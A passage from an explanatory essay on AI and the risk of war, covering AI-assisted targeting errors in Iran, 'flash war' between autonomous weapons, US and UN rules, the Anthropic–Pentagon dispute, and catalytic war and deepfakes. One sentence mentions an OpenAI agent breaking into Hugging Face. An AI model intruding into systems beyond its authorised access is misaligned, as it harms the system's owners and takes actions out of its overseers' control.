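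Speed probably made the mistake harder to catch. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but fifty teams working in parallel would have over an hour for each, so how carefully people can check depends on staffing as well as software. The military also had seven years to correct the record on the school, so the speed of the campaign can't fully explain the mistake.

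More automation might have helped. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps and flag anything that looks wrong. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

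The strike on Minab is evidence that armed forces rely on AI in a war they have already chosen to fight, not that AI can start one. A similar mistake could still cause a crisis if it hit a country outside the fighting. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had misidentified the building. China was furious and the United States apologised, but they did not go to war.

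### Weapons that react to each other

People approved the strikes in Iran, however quickly. If both sides used autonomous weapons that could fire without approval, a fight might begin before anyone knew about it. For example, two navies might send armed drone boats to a disputed strait, programmed to defend themselves. One boat mistakenly classifies a manoeuvre as an attack and fires. Boats on the other side fire back, more join in, and commanders find out only after several have sunk.

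In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compared such a "flash war" to the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold more when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and led the first program to sell more. The Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent at its lowest point, mostly within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss.

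The crash shows how programs that each follow sensible rules can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. Testing one side's system alone wouldn't reveal this, because the behaviour depends on both sides' systems. Traders at least share a market with published rules, but armed forces hide how their weapons work from their opponents.

Markets also have authorities that can stop everyone at once. During the 2010 flash crash, the exchange automatically paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. A flash war would be worse in this respect, because no authority can pause two hostile navies or undo the sinking of a ship.

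But the comparison also overstates the danger, because a price crash does its damage without further decisions, while a skirmish becomes a war only if leaders choose to keep fighting. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

War games give some support to both views. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a game about a future conflict in East Asia. The speed of autonomous systems in the game led to escalation that players hadn't intended. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, so a government might hand over more control when tension was highest. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that players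 responded less aggressively to the loss of a drone than to that of a crewed aircraft. Autonomous weapons might therefore make clashes more frequent but less likely to provoke an aggressive response, at least while only machines are lost.

Leaders would find it harder to hold back if a clash hit anything connected with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons could attack such sites and prompt nuclear retaliation. It says that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons. The association suggests that nuclear-armed countries discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. A firebreak would work roughly like the exchange's five-second pause, but each country would have to build its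 own and trust that its rival had done the same.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The Defense Department's directive on them, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts from these reviews some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles, because a person may be too slow. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

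The directive requires developers to reduce the chance of unintended attacks, which helps guard against faulty weapons. It does less to stop two working systems from provoking each other, because American reviewers can't test an opponent's weapons.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. An expert group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out what new rules might contain. The group needs consensus, so a single country can block a text. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject and three voted against. Such resolutions aren't binding, and the United States opposed a similar one a year later. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically limited autonomous weapons.

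With so little binding law, the US Defense Department and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, argued early in 2026 over limits on the military use of AI. The department wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's models weren't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. The department said it had no plans to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for either purpose, but that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may lawfully do.

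On 27 February, the day before the Iran war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a transition period for the military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

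Both sides had a reasonable point, since a manufacturer knows best where its model fails, and elected governments usually decide how to fight wars. But a contract is a weak barrier against autonomous weapons because the military can find another supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, and said the agreement also limited surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic's restrictions also didn't prevent the use of Claude in Iran, since people still approved the targets there.

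### Provocation and catalytic war

A third party could also provoke a war between two countries. Cold War strategists called this *catalytic war*, and Herman Kahn discussed it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). They worried that a smaller country might secretly attack one superpower, which would blame the other and retaliate. James Johnson revived the idea in *Catalytic nuclear war in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), arguing that AI could give small states and non-state groups new ways to provoke a nuclear crisis.

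No third party is known to have used this method to start a nuclear war or a war between superpowers. The plotter would have to fool two governments with large intelligence services, and both would have reason to punish it if they found out. The victim would also have to retaliate before investigating. Catalytic war is therefore most plausible when two countries already expect to fight and believe they have little time.

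False reports have had serious effects even without AI. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a fabricated story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. In 2017 hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of the country's news agency. Four Arab governments soon cut ties with Qatar, though they had older grievances and might have done so anyway. False reports can also arise without forgery. In August 1964 American officials misread signals and believed, as they were already inclined to, that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for a second time. The second attack almost certainly never happened, but reports of it helped persuade Congress to authorise a much larger war.

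AI has made convincing falsehoods easier to produce. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he quickly denied it. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, several Indian news outlets repeated a fake video in which a Pakistani military spokesman admitted losing two jets. In the war between Israel and Iran the following month, the BBC found that the three most-viewed fake videos had over 100 million views in total.

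None of these fakes is known to have caused a military attack, and people apparently made or spread all of them. The fakes were aimed largely at the public, but a government deciding on war can check them against satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from its own forces. A forgery could still matter if it angered the public enough to make restraint politically difficult, or if leaders wanted an excuse for war. Once people know that fakes are common, a government could also dismiss genuine evidence of its own attack as AI-made.

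An AI agent might also provoke a crisis by accident. If an agent broke into a foreign military network, as OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, officials in the targeted country might reasonably blame the government of the country it came from. They would see a real intrusion, and a claim that nobody had ordered it would sound like an excuse. Detailed records of the agent's actions could help its developer show what had happened, if the two governments were willing to talk.

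Direct contact between governments has helped with this kind of confusion before. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, unidentified aircraft and boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the coast of Egypt. Some American officials at first feared the Soviet Union was responsible, but the attackers were Israeli, and Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. When American planes took off to help, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain where they were going and why.
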